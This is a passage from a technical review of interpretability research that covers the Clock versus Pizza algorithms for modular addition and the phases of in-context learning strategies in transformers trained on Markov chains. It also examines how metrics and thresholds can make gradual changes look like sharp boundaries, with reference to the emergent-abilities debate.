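Zhong and colleagues interpolated between the two architectures with an attention rate $\alpha$, replacing each attention matrix $M$ with $\alpha M+(1-\alpha)J$, where $J$ is the all-ones matrix. Model A's architecture has $\alpha=0$ and Model B's has $\alpha=1$. In one experiment they fixed the width at 128 and drew $\alpha$ at random. In another they also varied the width from 32 to 512. They trained each network for 20,000 epochs on 80% of the pairs and kept only those that reached 100% validation accuracy, so differences in performance cannot explain the boundary.

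Networks mostly scored as Pizzas at low attention rates and as Clocks at high ones. The switch came at a higher attention rate in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because linear layers become more capable as they widen, while each attention weight remains a single number. They then tried ordinary attention at a width of 1,024, outside the original range, and after several tries obtained a network slightly more Pizza-like than Model A, with a symmetricity of 99.5% and an irrelevance of 0.156. This supports the trend, but since it took several tries, such networks may not be typical at that width.

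The map leaves out most of the successful networks because Zhong and colleagues first filtered them by circularity. To compute circularity, they took the first four principal components of the embedding (the four directions in which the number vectors vary most), measured how much of each a single wave explains, and averaged the four shares. They kept only networks with an average of at least 99.5%, so even if three components were perfect waves, a single wave had to explain at least 98% of the fourth.

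Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers passed the filter, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left their algorithms for future study. The boundary therefore applies to only about a third of the one-layer networks, and the two labels do not cover every mechanism in the sweep. The filter makes the plots less noisy, but it may also remove more networks from some regions than from others, since non-circular networks appeared at low attention rates.

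Zhong and colleagues then labeled each remaining network in two ways, by whether its symmetricity was above 98% and by whether its irrelevance was below 0.6. They used logistic regression to fit a line to each set of labels. Each line estimates where a network is equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold. Standard logistic regression on two settings always produces a straight boundary, so a straight line on the map is not evidence that the true boundary is straight. The line also doesn't show the width of the mixed zone around it.

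The cut-off of 0.6 doesn't match the ranges given in the paper's text, where a typical Pizza scores from 0 to 0.4 and a typical Clock from 0.4 to 1. A network with a score of 0.5 is a Clock by those ranges but falls on the Pizza side of the fitted boundary. In terms of variance, $a-b$ accounts for about 75% of the variation in this network's correct logits. The two cut-offs correspond to 84% and 64%, and neither algorithm gives a reason to prefer one of these figures. (A later section deals with the effect of thresholds in general.)

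### Networks in between

Zhong and colleagues report "sharp algorithmic phase transitions" in their introduction, but when they discuss the sweep, they say that the "continuous phase change" suggests that some networks fall between the two algorithms. They propose that some components of such a hybrid could act as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

The two measures would classify a hybrid network with four exact Clock circles and one exact Pizza circle differently. The Clock circles add the same amount to every correct logit, so all the variation comes from the Pizza circle and depends on $a-b$. Distance irrelevance is therefore 0, the same as for a pure Pizza. Gradient symmetricity is far below 98%, because the gradients of the four Clock circles don't match.

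When the measures conflict in this way, Zhong and colleagues treat distance irrelevance as decisive for identifying a Pizza and use high symmetricity to rule out a Clock. This hybrid would count as a Pizza, even though four-fifths of its circles are Clocks. But in their data, networks with low irrelevance almost always had symmetricity near 100%, so such clean hybrids seem to be rare.

A network's label can also change during training. In a run with ordinary attention, Zhong and colleagues saw an early Pizza-like pattern that gradually disappeared. If they had stopped all runs much earlier, some networks on the Clock side might have counted as Pizzas.

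### The reply: one disc in both architectures

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, reject the distinction between the two algorithms. They looked at the preactivations (inputs to ReLU) of the first layer of neurons after attention. If attention had already added the angles, these preactivations would form a circle on which all pairs with the same sum share a point, whereas they would fill a disc if the network had only averaged the vectors.

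Their analysis builds on McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, who found that most first-layer neurons are close to what they call simple neurons. The preactivation of a simple neuron is a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$ at the same frequency $f$:

$$N(a,b)=\cos(\theta_a+\phi_L)+\cos(\theta_b+\phi_R),\qquad \theta_a=2\pi fa/p.$$

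The phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ determine which values of $a$ and $b$ the neuron responds to most strongly.

The main theorem concerns a group of simple neurons with the same frequency. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the group's preactivations lie on the two-dimensional disc formed by adding $E_a$ and $E_b$. Otherwise they lie on a torus, which takes four dimensions and keeps $a$ and $b$ separate. The Clock's circle cannot occur in either case.

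The assumption almost directly rules out the Clock. A wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$ contains no product of the two, so a network of simple neurons cannot have multiplied them yet. This argument depends on how well real networks fit the assumption, and the fit is not perfect. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that with ordinary attention, a few first-layer neurons also contain a wave in $a+b$. They conclude that attention acts as a weak non-linearity, too weak to do all of the multiplication.

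Their most direct evidence comes from a Clock network and a Pizza network downloaded from Zhong and colleagues' published collection. They examined one frequency group in each. In both, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in the preactivations, the points formed nearly the same disc, and the neurons were most active when $a$ was close to $b$. So the dependence on $a-b$ that Zhong and colleagues had treated as the mark of a Pizza was also present in a Clock network. Differences in training between the two research teams cannot explain this result.

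For a larger sample, they trained networks with constant attention, with ordinary attention, and with two designs without attention. MLP-Add adds the two input vectors and passes the sum to the neurons, while MLP-Concat places the vectors side by side. According to two appendices, there were 703 networks of each architecture, or 2,812 in total, although the main text reads as if 703 were the total.

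For every neuron, they recorded the pair $(a,b)$ that activated it most. After an adjustment for frequency, this pair lies on the diagonal $a=b$ when the phases are equal. They then compared architectures by maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. They also recomputed the two older measures, this time computing gradient symmetricity over every triple instead of 100 random ones.

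| Comparison | Distance by strongest activation | Distance by gradient symmetricity | Distance by distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant vs ordinary attention | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Constant attention vs MLP-Add | 0.10 | 1.27 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary attention vs MLP-Add | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Constant attention vs MLP-Concat | 0.20 | 1.35 | 1.23 |
| Ordinary attention vs MLP-Concat | 0.17 | 1.24 | 1.10 |

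The first column supports the claim that the two attention architectures are nearly alike. The paper gives the distance between them as 0.034 in a table and 0.024 in a figure caption, but both are small. The topology also supports the claim. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues counted the holes in the shape that the preactivations form in 100 networks of each type. In the first layer, this shape was mostly a disc for both kinds of attention and for MLP-Add, and a torus for MLP-Concat.

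The second column doesn't support it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues write that the attention transformers are "very close to each other under all metrics", yet in their own table they describe the distance of 0.78 as a "very strong difference". Their claim that neither older measure *always* separates the two architectures is better supported, because the scores of individual networks overlap. But Zhong and colleagues did not equate architecture with algorithm. Their network of width 1,024 had ordinary attention and scored as a Pizza, so some overlap would be expected on their account too.

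Pooling also helps explain why the first two columns differ so much. The comparison by strongest activation mixes the neurons of all the networks with the same architecture, while the older measures give each network its own score. If half the networks had equal phases and half had widely different ones, the pooled distribution could look the same as if every network contained a mixture of the two. The individual networks can therefore differ even when the distance between pooled distributions is small.

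### One kind of neuron, two logit formulas

The older measures have the most trouble with MLP-Concat. It has low symmetricity and high irrelevance, like a Clock, but no attention to perform the multiplication. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the measures only detect whether a neuron's two phases differ.

A short calculation makes this plausible. Suppose each simple neuron feeds the answer $c$ with weight $\cos(\theta_c+\phi_L+\phi_R)$, the form that McCracken and colleagues use. Write the phases as $\phi_L=\phi+\delta$ and $\phi_R=\phi-\delta$, so that they differ by $2\delta$. With many neurons and evenly spread values of $\phi$, the logit is proportional to

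$$g(a-b)\,\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c),\qquad g(a-b)=\text{average over }\delta\text{ of }\Big|\cos\Big(\tfrac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}+\delta\Big)\Big|.$$

If $\delta=0$ in every neuron, $g$ equals the Pizza's extra factor. Yip and colleagues derived this case as an integral, and the neurons of their main constant-attention network approximated it to within 3% to 5%. If $\delta$ takes all angles equally often, $g$ is constant at $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, and the logits follow the Clock formula even though the network never multiplies $E_a$ by $E_b$. Clock-like logits are therefore not enough to show that a network uses the Clock mechanism Zhong and colleagues describe.

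A smooth path also connects the two formulas. If the phase differences are spread evenly up to 90° either way, $g$ is 0.90 when $a=b$ and 0.37 when the numbers are opposite, compared with 1 and 0 for an exact Pizza. As the phases spread out further, the dependence on $a-b$ fades without a jump. A sweep of real networks could still show a jump, because training might favour the two ends of the path, but nothing in the algorithms themselves requires one.

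Sager and colleagues applied the 0.6 cut-off to networks that, like MLP-Concat, take the two inputs side by side and have no attention. Every seed of every learning rule scored between 0.976 and 0.990. They concluded, rightly, that none was a Pizza. But at their modulus of 31, correct logits that varied purely at random would also score about 0.98, so these scores don't show that the networks use the other algorithm.

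They therefore also tested how much the Pizza's terms improve a fit that already includes the Clock's. A good fit to one logit formula proves little, because the two formulas overlap so much that each explains 81% of the variance in artificial logits made from the other. Adding the Pizza's terms improved the fit by at most 0.0012 of the variance, compared with 0.19 for an artificial Pizza. This test is more informative than comparing two separate fits because it looks for what is specific to the Pizza.

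### The same algorithm at which level?

The two groups' disagreement is partly factual. Zhong and colleagues say that a Clock network uses attention to multiply, before the neurons act. The disc in their published Clock network is good evidence against this, at least for most of the computation in the frequency group that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined. Freezing attention at its average value in a trained Clock network could test the claim further. This should destroy the network's ability to add if attention does the multiplying, but much of that ability should survive if attention is only a weak non-linearity.

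The rest of the disagreement is about what counts as one algorithm. Zhong and colleagues look at logits and gradients, which reflect the whole network, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concentrate on the first layer. Two networks can form the same disc in that layer and still process it differently in later layers. The logits of Models A and B depend on $a-b$ to very different degrees, even if both models form the same disc.

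McCracken and colleagues place the common algorithm at an even higher level. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, in which the remainders for several factors determine the remainder for their product. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors, but each frequency leaves several answers nearly tied, much as several numbers share a remainder. A few frequencies together single out one answer.

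The number of frequencies needed provably grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and logarithmic curves fit the numbers found in trained networks well. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* reports that the curves for Clock and Pizza architectures have nearly identical constants.

This template helps explain what the solutions have in common, but it is too general to separate them. McCracken and colleagues write that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the features it requires. The later paper treats the circuits as equivalent too, and places the disc and the torus in one family because the disc is a linear projection of the torus. But that projection discards information, since it sends all exactly opposite pairs to the centre of the disc, whereas they remain distinct on the torus. The same weakness distinguishes the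 Pizza formula from the Clock's.

McCracken and colleagues blame much of the earlier confusion on comparisons that mixed levels of abstraction. Sun and Toneva (2026) make a similar point formally in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, finding that a definition of "same algorithm" leads to pathological results if it fixes no level of abstraction. They instead propose generating many variants of each network that preserve its mechanism, then checking whether the two sets of variants can be distinguished by the similarity of their internal representations.

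They calibrated the method on transformers that they had programmed to detect whether ten numbers form a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of the transformers sorted the numbers and two counted them. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement averaged 0.43 among the sorting transformers and 0.01 between the sorting and counting ones. The four sorting transformers could reasonably be considered one algorithm or four, depending on how much detail matters.

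The choice of measure also determines what a map of attention rates shows. The label changes from Pizza to Clock along the axis if networks are classified by their logits, but stays the same if they are classified by the shared template. First-layer geometry looks alike at the two ends, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained networks only at attention rates of 0 and 1. Measuring each network's phase differences at intermediate rates would show whether the differences spread gradually or the networks fall into two groups.

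## How are in-context learning strategies sorted into phases?

Clock and Pizza networks both give the right answers, so researchers have to look beyond the answers to tell them apart. In-context learning is a network's ability to adapt its predictions to the sequence it is reading without changing its weights. Different strategies for doing this usually lead to different predictions, so researchers can compare them more directly, by calculating what each strategy would predict and checking which one best matches a trained network's predictions.

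### Four ways to continue a sequence

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to continue sequences from Markov chains. A Markov chain moves at random between a fixed set of states, here ten, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A table of these probabilities, the transition matrix, defines the chain. Before training, the researchers drew $K$ random transition matrices and kept them fixed. They generated each training sequence from one of the $K$ chains, without a label identifying the chain. The control parameter is $K$, which sets the diversity of the training data.

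A network can memorise the $K$ matrices, work out which chain produced the sequence so far (the context), and predict from that chain's matrix. It can instead estimate the probabilities from the context alone, which also works for chains it has never seen. In both cases, it can use the frequencies of single states or of pairs of neighbouring states. Gibson and colleagues define an ideal predictor for each of the four resulting strategies.

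The generalising predictors count. If $\mu$ is the current state and there are $C$ possible states, they give the next state $\tau$ the probability

$$\text{1-Gen: }\frac{n_\tau+1}{n+C},\qquad \text{2-Gen: }\frac{m_{\tau\mu}+1}{n_\mu+C},$$

where $n_\tau$ is how often $\tau$ occurs among the $n$ states so far, $m_{\tau\mu}$ is how often it has followed $\mu$, and $n_\mu$ is the total number of transitions out of $\mu$. The memorising predictors average the training matrices, weighting each by the probability that its chain produced the context. 1-Mem calculates that probability from the share of time each chain spends in each state, and 2-Mem calculates it from the transitions.

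Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two training chains. One chain switches state 90% of the time, and the other stays in the same state 90% of the time. After the context A B A B A, the four predictors give different predictions for the next state.

| Predictor | Evidence used | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | two of the five states are B | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 |
| 2-Gen | B followed A both times | 3/4 = 0.75 |
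| 1-Mem | both chains spend half their time in each state, so they tie | 0.50 |
| 2-Mem | four switches are 6,561 times likelier under the switching chain | 0.90 |

On the training chains, 2-Mem performs best of the four strategies. It gets close to its best performance after about 100 states, whereas 2-Gen needs about 10,000 to perform comparably. On a new chain, 2-Mem can only use a blend of matrices that belong to other chains.

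### Matching a network to a predictor

To compare a network's output $\hat\pi_\theta$ with a predictor $\hat\pi$, Gibson and colleagues use

$$D(\hat\pi,\hat\pi_\theta)=\tfrac12\big\langle D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi_\theta)\big\rangle_{\text{training chains}}+\tfrac12\big\langle D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi_\theta)\big\rangle_{\text{new chains}}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. The angle brackets denote averages over sequences, and the divergence is also averaged over positions in each sequence. The new chains matter because 2-Gen and 2-Mem make nearly the same predictions on training chains once the context is long enough.

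Gibson and colleagues trained networks at eight values of $K$, doubling from 8 to 1,024, for a million steps each. They saved the networks at intervals, so their map has training time on one axis and $K$ on the other. Early in training, networks at almost every $K$ were closest to 1-Gen. With few chains, they then moved to 1-Mem and gradually on to 2-Mem. With many chains, they switched abruptly from 1-Gen to 2-Gen without memorising. At intermediate values of $K$, they reached 2-Gen and stayed there for a while before drifting to 2-Mem.

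Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) had already mapped these four phases under other names in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*. They built on a 2023 study of linear regression by Raventós and colleagues, who found that networks began to solve new problems once the number of training problems passed a threshold.

The divergence is not always a reliable way to classify networks. At large $K$, some networks appear close to both 1-Gen and 1-Mem because both predictors give all ten states nearly equal probability. Labeling these networks by their nearest predictor may therefore depend on a tiny difference. When Gibson and colleagues tried chains with sparser transitions, the training loss showed that networks had reached 2-Mem, but the divergence did not, probably because the ideal predictor makes extreme predictions on new chains.

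### Reading the phase from attention

Gibson and colleagues also looked inside the networks and measured four properties of their attention.

- **Previous-state attention** is the average share of first-layer attention that goes to the position just before the current one.
- **The induction-head score** is the share of second-layer attention that goes to positions right after earlier occurrences of the current state. An induction head is a pair of attention layers that looks up what followed the current state before.
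- **The effective number of positions**, measured separately in each of the two layers, is the exponential of the entropy of the attention weights, the formula that Bereska and colleagues used to count features.

| Phase | Previous-state attention | Positions, layer 1 | Induction-head score | Positions, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | low | many | low | not diagnostic |
| 1-Mem | low | many | low | not diagnostic |
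| 2-Gen | high | few | high | few |
| 2-Mem | high | few | low | many |

These readouts reproduce most of the behavioural map without using the networks' predictions, so they are good evidence that the phases differ internally. But 1-Gen and 1-Mem have the same signature, so attention cannot separate them, and they are also the hardest phases to separate by behaviour at large $K$.

Gibson and colleagues separated 1-Gen from 1-Mem by tracing circuits, replacing the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the output changed. In 1-Gen, the first feedforward block (a small network that processes each position separately) turns the state frequencies directly into a prediction, and the current state plays almost no part. In 1-Mem, the current state matters and both feedforward blocks contribute. They traced the generalising circuits in a network with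 $K=1{,}024$ and the memorising circuits in one with $K=32$, both far from the border between generalising and memorising.

In the 2-Mem circuit, the first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states, and the second attention layer averages these codes into a single vector that identifies the chain. The second feedforward block then combines this vector with the current state to make the prediction. When Gibson and colleagues copied the vector from one sequence into another, the network predicted according to the first sequence's chain, which is strong causal evidence for their account. Copying the vector still worked at $K=64$ and $K=128$, but many more connections were needed to recover the network's performance, so the 2-Mem label covers circuits of quite different complexity.

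Gibson and colleagues removed the induction head by forcing the second attention layer to attend equally to all positions. The same four behavioural phases still appeared once the network's internal vectors had about 100 dimensions, enough to hold all $10\times10$ transition frequencies. These networks reach 2-Gen by storing the frequencies in the averaged vector, so matching outputs to 2-Gen does not show that a network has an induction head. Classifying these networks by induction-head score would give them a different label, because with uniform attention over ten states the score stays near the share of time spent in the current state, roughly 0.1 to 0.2.

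### Why one change is abrupt and the other gradual

An induction head has two parts, and neither is much use alone. The first layer marks each position with the state that came before it, and the second searches for marks that match the current state. Let $\delta$ be the strength of the marking and $\beta$ the strength of the matching. To a first approximation, the benefit of the induction head is proportional to $\beta\delta$, which is negligible while both are near zero, so the network is slow to leave 1-Gen.

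Gibson and colleagues showed, in a simplified transformer, that small statistical biases make both parts start to develop. For example, a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, which weakly pushes the first layer to attend to the previous state. Both strengths then grow slowly until they are around 1, when the softmax (the function that turns scores into attention weights) sharpens quickly and the loss drops. As the researchers' theory predicts, $\delta$ grew with the square of training time instead of linearly when they removed the bias that acts on it.

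The theory explains the suddenness better than the timing. It predicts how the waiting time grows with sequence length. That prediction held in a fuller network trained with plain gradient descent, but it did not hold with rotary position encoding, which the networks in the main sweep use.

No comparable theory explains the gradual change from 1-Mem to 2-Mem. One plausible reason it is gradual is that any information about pairs helps to identify the chain, so even partial progress is useful. Also, when there are few chains and the context is long, 1-Mem and 2-Mem both find the right matrix, so their outputs differ little. The change inside the network may be less gradual than the change in its output. Gibson and colleagues report that previous-state attention rises sharply when the network enters either pair-based phase.

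### The first threshold

$K_1^*$ is the number of chains, $K$, above which a network develops an induction head at some point in training. Gibson and colleagues counted a network as having an induction head if its induction-head score passed 0.45 within 10,000 steps, and found that this began to happen at $K_1^*\approx94$.

The exact cut-off of 0.45 matters little here, because few networks had intermediate scores. The lowest loss that networks reached on new chains also dropped sharply at the same $K$. At $K=94$, 64 seeds split into two groups, one that developed the induction head early and one that had not developed it after 50,000 steps. Those 50,000 steps are five times the limit used in the search, so the training budget does not seem to create this boundary, although it did create the one for networks held at a high weight norm.

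Gibson and colleagues explain the split as a race. They treat the network's output as a mixture of two subcircuits,

$$\hat\pi\approx\vartheta\,\hat\pi_a+(1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_b.$$

Training raises $\vartheta$ when subcircuit $a$ predicts better than $b$. Because $\vartheta$ also scales the learning signal to $a$, and $1-\vartheta$ scales the signal to $b$, an early advantage for either subcircuit grows. Increasing the number of chains $K$ slows memorisation but barely affects how fast the induction head forms, so above some $K$ the induction head dominates.

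They tested this by changing how fast the network learns each strategy. Cutting the learning signal for previous-state attention to a tenth roughly doubled $K_1^*$. Telling the network which chain had generated each sequence, which speeds up memorisation, raised $K_1^*$ about tenfold. The threshold therefore depends on these learning speeds and can vary widely for the same architecture.

### The second threshold

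Between $K_1^*$ and a higher value, $K_2^*$, networks generalise first and memorise later. Above $K_2^*$, they should keep generalising however long training lasts. This is hard to observe directly, because a network that has not yet memorised might do so with more training.

Gibson and colleagues therefore measured the time $\Delta\tau_K$ between the start of 2-Gen and the moment when the training loss fell below that of the ideal 2-Gen predictor, which requires some memorisation. They fitted

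$$\Delta\tau_K\propto(K_2^*-K)^{-\gamma}$$

to the median of four seeds at each $K$ and obtained $\gamma\approx2$ and $K_2^*\approx7{,}000$. At that value, the wait becomes infinite.

This estimate is much less secure than the first. If we ignore a fitted offset, the wait grows under the formula by only a third between $K=128$ and $K=1{,}024$, but 36-fold between $K=1{,}024$ and $K=6{,}000$. The evidence for a divergence therefore has to come from runs with thousands of chains, which are also the slowest.

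As a check, they counted how many training chains each network had memorised, treating a chain as memorised if the network beat 2-Gen on its sequences by a small margin. Above about 256 chains, the share memorised fell roughly linearly, and would reach zero near $K=5{,}000$ if the trend continued. The two estimates agree reasonably well, but the second involves two extrapolations, since each share is already a projection of where training would end.

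They attribute $K_2^*$ to limited capacity. In a simplified model of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the block that turns the chain vector into predictions lowered the threshold by a factor of ten, while changing the encoder's depth had almost no effect.

The count also shows that networks in the 2-Mem phase need not be pure memorisers. With several hundred chains, a network can memorise some and handle the others as a generaliser would. It is still in the 2-Mem phase if its average training loss is below that of 2-Gen.

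### What the nearest label hides

Gibson and colleagues plot the distance to each predictor separately, which keeps the information about such mixtures. Labeling each network only with its nearest predictor would discard that information.

If 2-Mem gives B a probability of 0.9 after some context and 2-Gen gives it 0.1, a network that weights them 51% to 49% gives B a probability of 0.508. Its divergence is 0.355 from 2-Mem and 0.381 from 2-Gen, so it is labeled 2-Mem. A network that follows 2-Mem exactly, with zero divergence from it, gets the same label. Moving two percentage points of the first network's weight to 2-Gen would change its label.

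With more than two predictors, a mixture can be closest to a predictor that isn't one of its components. For example, if 1-Gen gives B a probability of 0.5 in the same context, the mixture is closer to 1-Gen than to either of its components. Averaging over many sequences makes this coincidence less likely, but the nearest predictor is informative only if the distance to it is small.

### Reporting weights instead

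Park and colleagues estimated the weights directly. They trained two-layer transformers on between 4 and 2,048 chains and described each network's output $p_{\text{model}}$ as a blend of the four strategies, choosing the weights $w_a$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[p_{\text{model}}-\sum_a w_a\,p_a\Big]^2,\qquad w_a\ge0,\quad \sum_a w_a=1.$$

With 64 chains, most of the weight moved from 1-Gen to 2-Gen and then, after about 1,000 steps, slowly to 2-Mem. A map of nearest labels would show this gradual shift as a boundary line.

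The blend fits well. The remaining error is around 0.001 in most of the map and rises to only about 0.005 at the borders between phases, where mixtures matter most. Park and colleagues also tried four arbitrary predictors, such as one that always predicts the same state. These produced no phases on their own and received almost no weight when combined with the real strategies.

If two predictors nearly coincide, many ways of dividing the weight between them fit equally well, so the weights don't solve the problem with 1-Gen and 1-Mem at large $K$. The weights also depend on the input. Park and colleagues fitted them on training chains and used them to predict performance on new chains. Predicted performance rose and fell with actual performance, but the networks always did slightly better than predicted, perhaps because they rely less on memorised chains when a sequence is unfamiliar.

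A blended output doesn't prove that a network contains two circuits. Gibson and colleagues' averaged-vector circuit can memorise or generalise, so it might produce intermediate predictions on its own. Park and colleagues found that attention patterns near the borders closely resemble a blend of the patterns on either side. This supports the idea that two circuits coexist, but the study did not include disabling one circuit to see whether the other still works. That test would also help with hybrid Clock and Pizza networks.

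The borders between phases depended on the architecture. In a network four times as wide, 2-Gen needed at least 1,024 chains to appear, up from 64. With learned position embeddings, the threshold rose from 64 to 256.

### A gradual trade-off

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, went further and predicted the weights from a formula. They used three simpler tasks: estimating the mix of balls in an urn, inferring a linear rule from examples, and classifying items. Each needs only one memorising predictor $M$ and one generalising predictor $G$. They place a network $h$ between the two with a relative distance,

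$$d_{\text{rel}}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{d(h,G)-d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right),$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance between outputs. It is 0 for a pure generaliser and 1 for a pure memoriser.

Their model gives $M$ a weight of $\sigma(\eta)=1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ and $G$ the rest, with

$$\eta=\gamma\,t^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta C.$$

Here $t$ is the number of training steps, $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memoriser's loss is on the training tasks, and $\Delta C$ is a penalty for its greater complexity. Complexity is estimated by compressing each predictor's code and data, and a parameter $\beta$ sets how heavily it counts. Early in training, the penalty outweighs the memoriser's lower loss, so the network generalises. Evidence for the memoriser then accumulates until the network switches to it. Adding tasks delays the switch because it makes the memoriser more complex.

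In this model, the border is the line $\eta=0$. At $\eta=0.04$, the memoriser has 51% of the weight. Its weight rises from 10% to 90% as $\eta$ goes from about −2.2 to 2.2. That range can cover a small or large distance on the map, depending on how fast $\eta$ changes across it. The networks changed fastest near the predicted line, and Wurgaft and colleagues call the boundary "crossover-like".

They fitted only the three parameters $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ in each setting, using networks saved during 11 training runs. Over 72 maps, the mean $R^2$ was 0.97 for regression, the mean agreement was 0.92 for classification and the mean rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns. This is impressive for so few parameters, although much of each map lies well inside one phase, where prediction is easier. The model has not been tested on the Markov chains, which would need four predictors, and the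 fits cover only sequences from the training tasks.

The formula also matters for $K_2^*$, because it implies that the time before memorisation takes over grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks but stays finite as long as memorising gives any advantage in loss. In the urn task, networks moved slowly towards memorisation even at high diversity, contrary to Raventós and colleagues' claim that more training only brings such networks closer to generalising. By this formula, a network trained on 10,000 chains may just need more training to memorise them, whereas Gibson and colleagues predict that it never will because it lacks the capacity. Wurgaft and colleagues' model compares ideal predictors and has no hard limit on what a network can store, so both accounts could be right about the networks they describe. At the highest diversities in the urn task, the switch came later than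 the formula predicts. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute this to their learning-rate schedule, but a capacity limit could have a similar effect.

Near $K_1^*$, some seeds develop an induction head and others memorise, with few in between, so a label describes each network well. Weights are more useful for the later drift from 2-Gen to 2-Mem, because each network passes through intermediate stages that a label would not capture.

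## How can the choice of metric or threshold create a sharp boundary?

Labeling a network by its nearest predictor can make a gradual change between strategies look like a sharp boundary on a map. The same can happen whenever researchers convert a continuous measurement into a pass or a fail. Some metrics, such as accuracy, do this by counting each answer as right or wrong. In other cases, researchers apply a cut-off afterwards to assign a label.

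### From a smooth score to a step

Zhao gives a minimal example. Suppose a network's underlying score on a task grows steadily with its scale $s$, as $z_s=a\log s+b$, and a benchmark counts the task as solved if $z_s$ is above a threshold $\tau$. The score never jumps, but the benchmark result switches from 0 to 1 at a single value of $s$.

The step can remain after averaging over seeds. Suppose the average score rises linearly from 0 to 1 across a sweep, the cut-off is 0.5, and individual runs vary around the average with a standard deviation of 0.02. The share of runs that pass then climbs from 10% to 90% within about 5% of the axis. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the same climb takes up about half the axis. The boundary is sharper in the first case because the runs vary less, even though the average score rises at the same rate in both.

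Exact match has a similar effect. It counts an answer as correct only if every token (a word or part of a word) is right. If a network gets each token right with probability $q$, independently of the others, it gets an $L$-token answer right with probability $q^L$.

| Accuracy per token | 5-token answers correct | 30-token answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
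| 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the number of wrong tokens. But on 100 questions with 30-token answers, the expected number of exact matches rises only from about 0 to 4, so the network still looks incapable of the task. Raising accuracy to 0.98 brings the expected number to 55. The apparent threshold also depends on answer length. The exact-match rate reaches one half at a per-token accuracy of 0.87 for 5-token answers and 0.977 for 30-token answers, so a network at 0.92 would be above the threshold on the 5-token benchmark but below it on the 30-token one.

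Answers in modular addition have only one token, so errors can't compound in this way. But accuracy still applies a cut-off to every pair, because an answer is right only if its logit is the highest. If the correct logit is below the highest incorrect logit by a similar amount on all unseen pairs, and the gap closes slowly, accuracy stays low for a long time and then rises sharply as the model starts getting most pairs right at about the same time.

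### The dispute over emergent abilities

This argument became prominent in a dispute about language models. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, such as multi-step reasoning, at which models do no better than chance until they reach a certain scale and then improve quickly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, they showed that exact match and accuracy can jump while the underlying token probabilities change smoothly and predictably. But according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they accepted that some discontinuities could be genuine and encouraged researchers to look for them in models' internal representations.

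In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested whether the jumps disappear under continuous metrics. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, evaluated them on 12 datasets about every 43 billion tokens, and plotted performance against pre-training loss, the average error in predicting the next token. On eight datasets, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which contain exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then gradually improved.

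For the exam questions, Du and colleagues also used two continuous measures. The average probability of the correct option stayed at chance until about the same loss. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, was already falling before that point. But a model's Brier score can fall without the model getting better at identifying the correct option. With four options, a model that gives 70% to an option picked at random and 10% to each of the others has an average Brier score of 1.02, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, although both are guessing. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as better than guessing, and the models did not score below that until the loss reached the threshold.

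This is good evidence that the flat stretch was not just caused by measuring accuracy. The question format does not explain it either, since performance on a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format improved from the start. But the curves bend rather than jump, because performance climbs gradually after leaving chance level at a particular loss. Schaeffer and colleagues' objection could also still apply to the word problems, because the continuous measures covered only the exam questions. The value of 2.2 is specific to this training text and the way it was split into tokens. All these measures describe performance, so the bend alone does not show that the mechanism changed.

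More recently, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports simultaneous sharp changes in several other continuous quantities, including word length and vocabulary, and concludes that the models really reorganise. The agreement would be more convincing if the quantities were less closely related. Word length and vocabulary both describe the words a model produces, so one change in its output can shift both.

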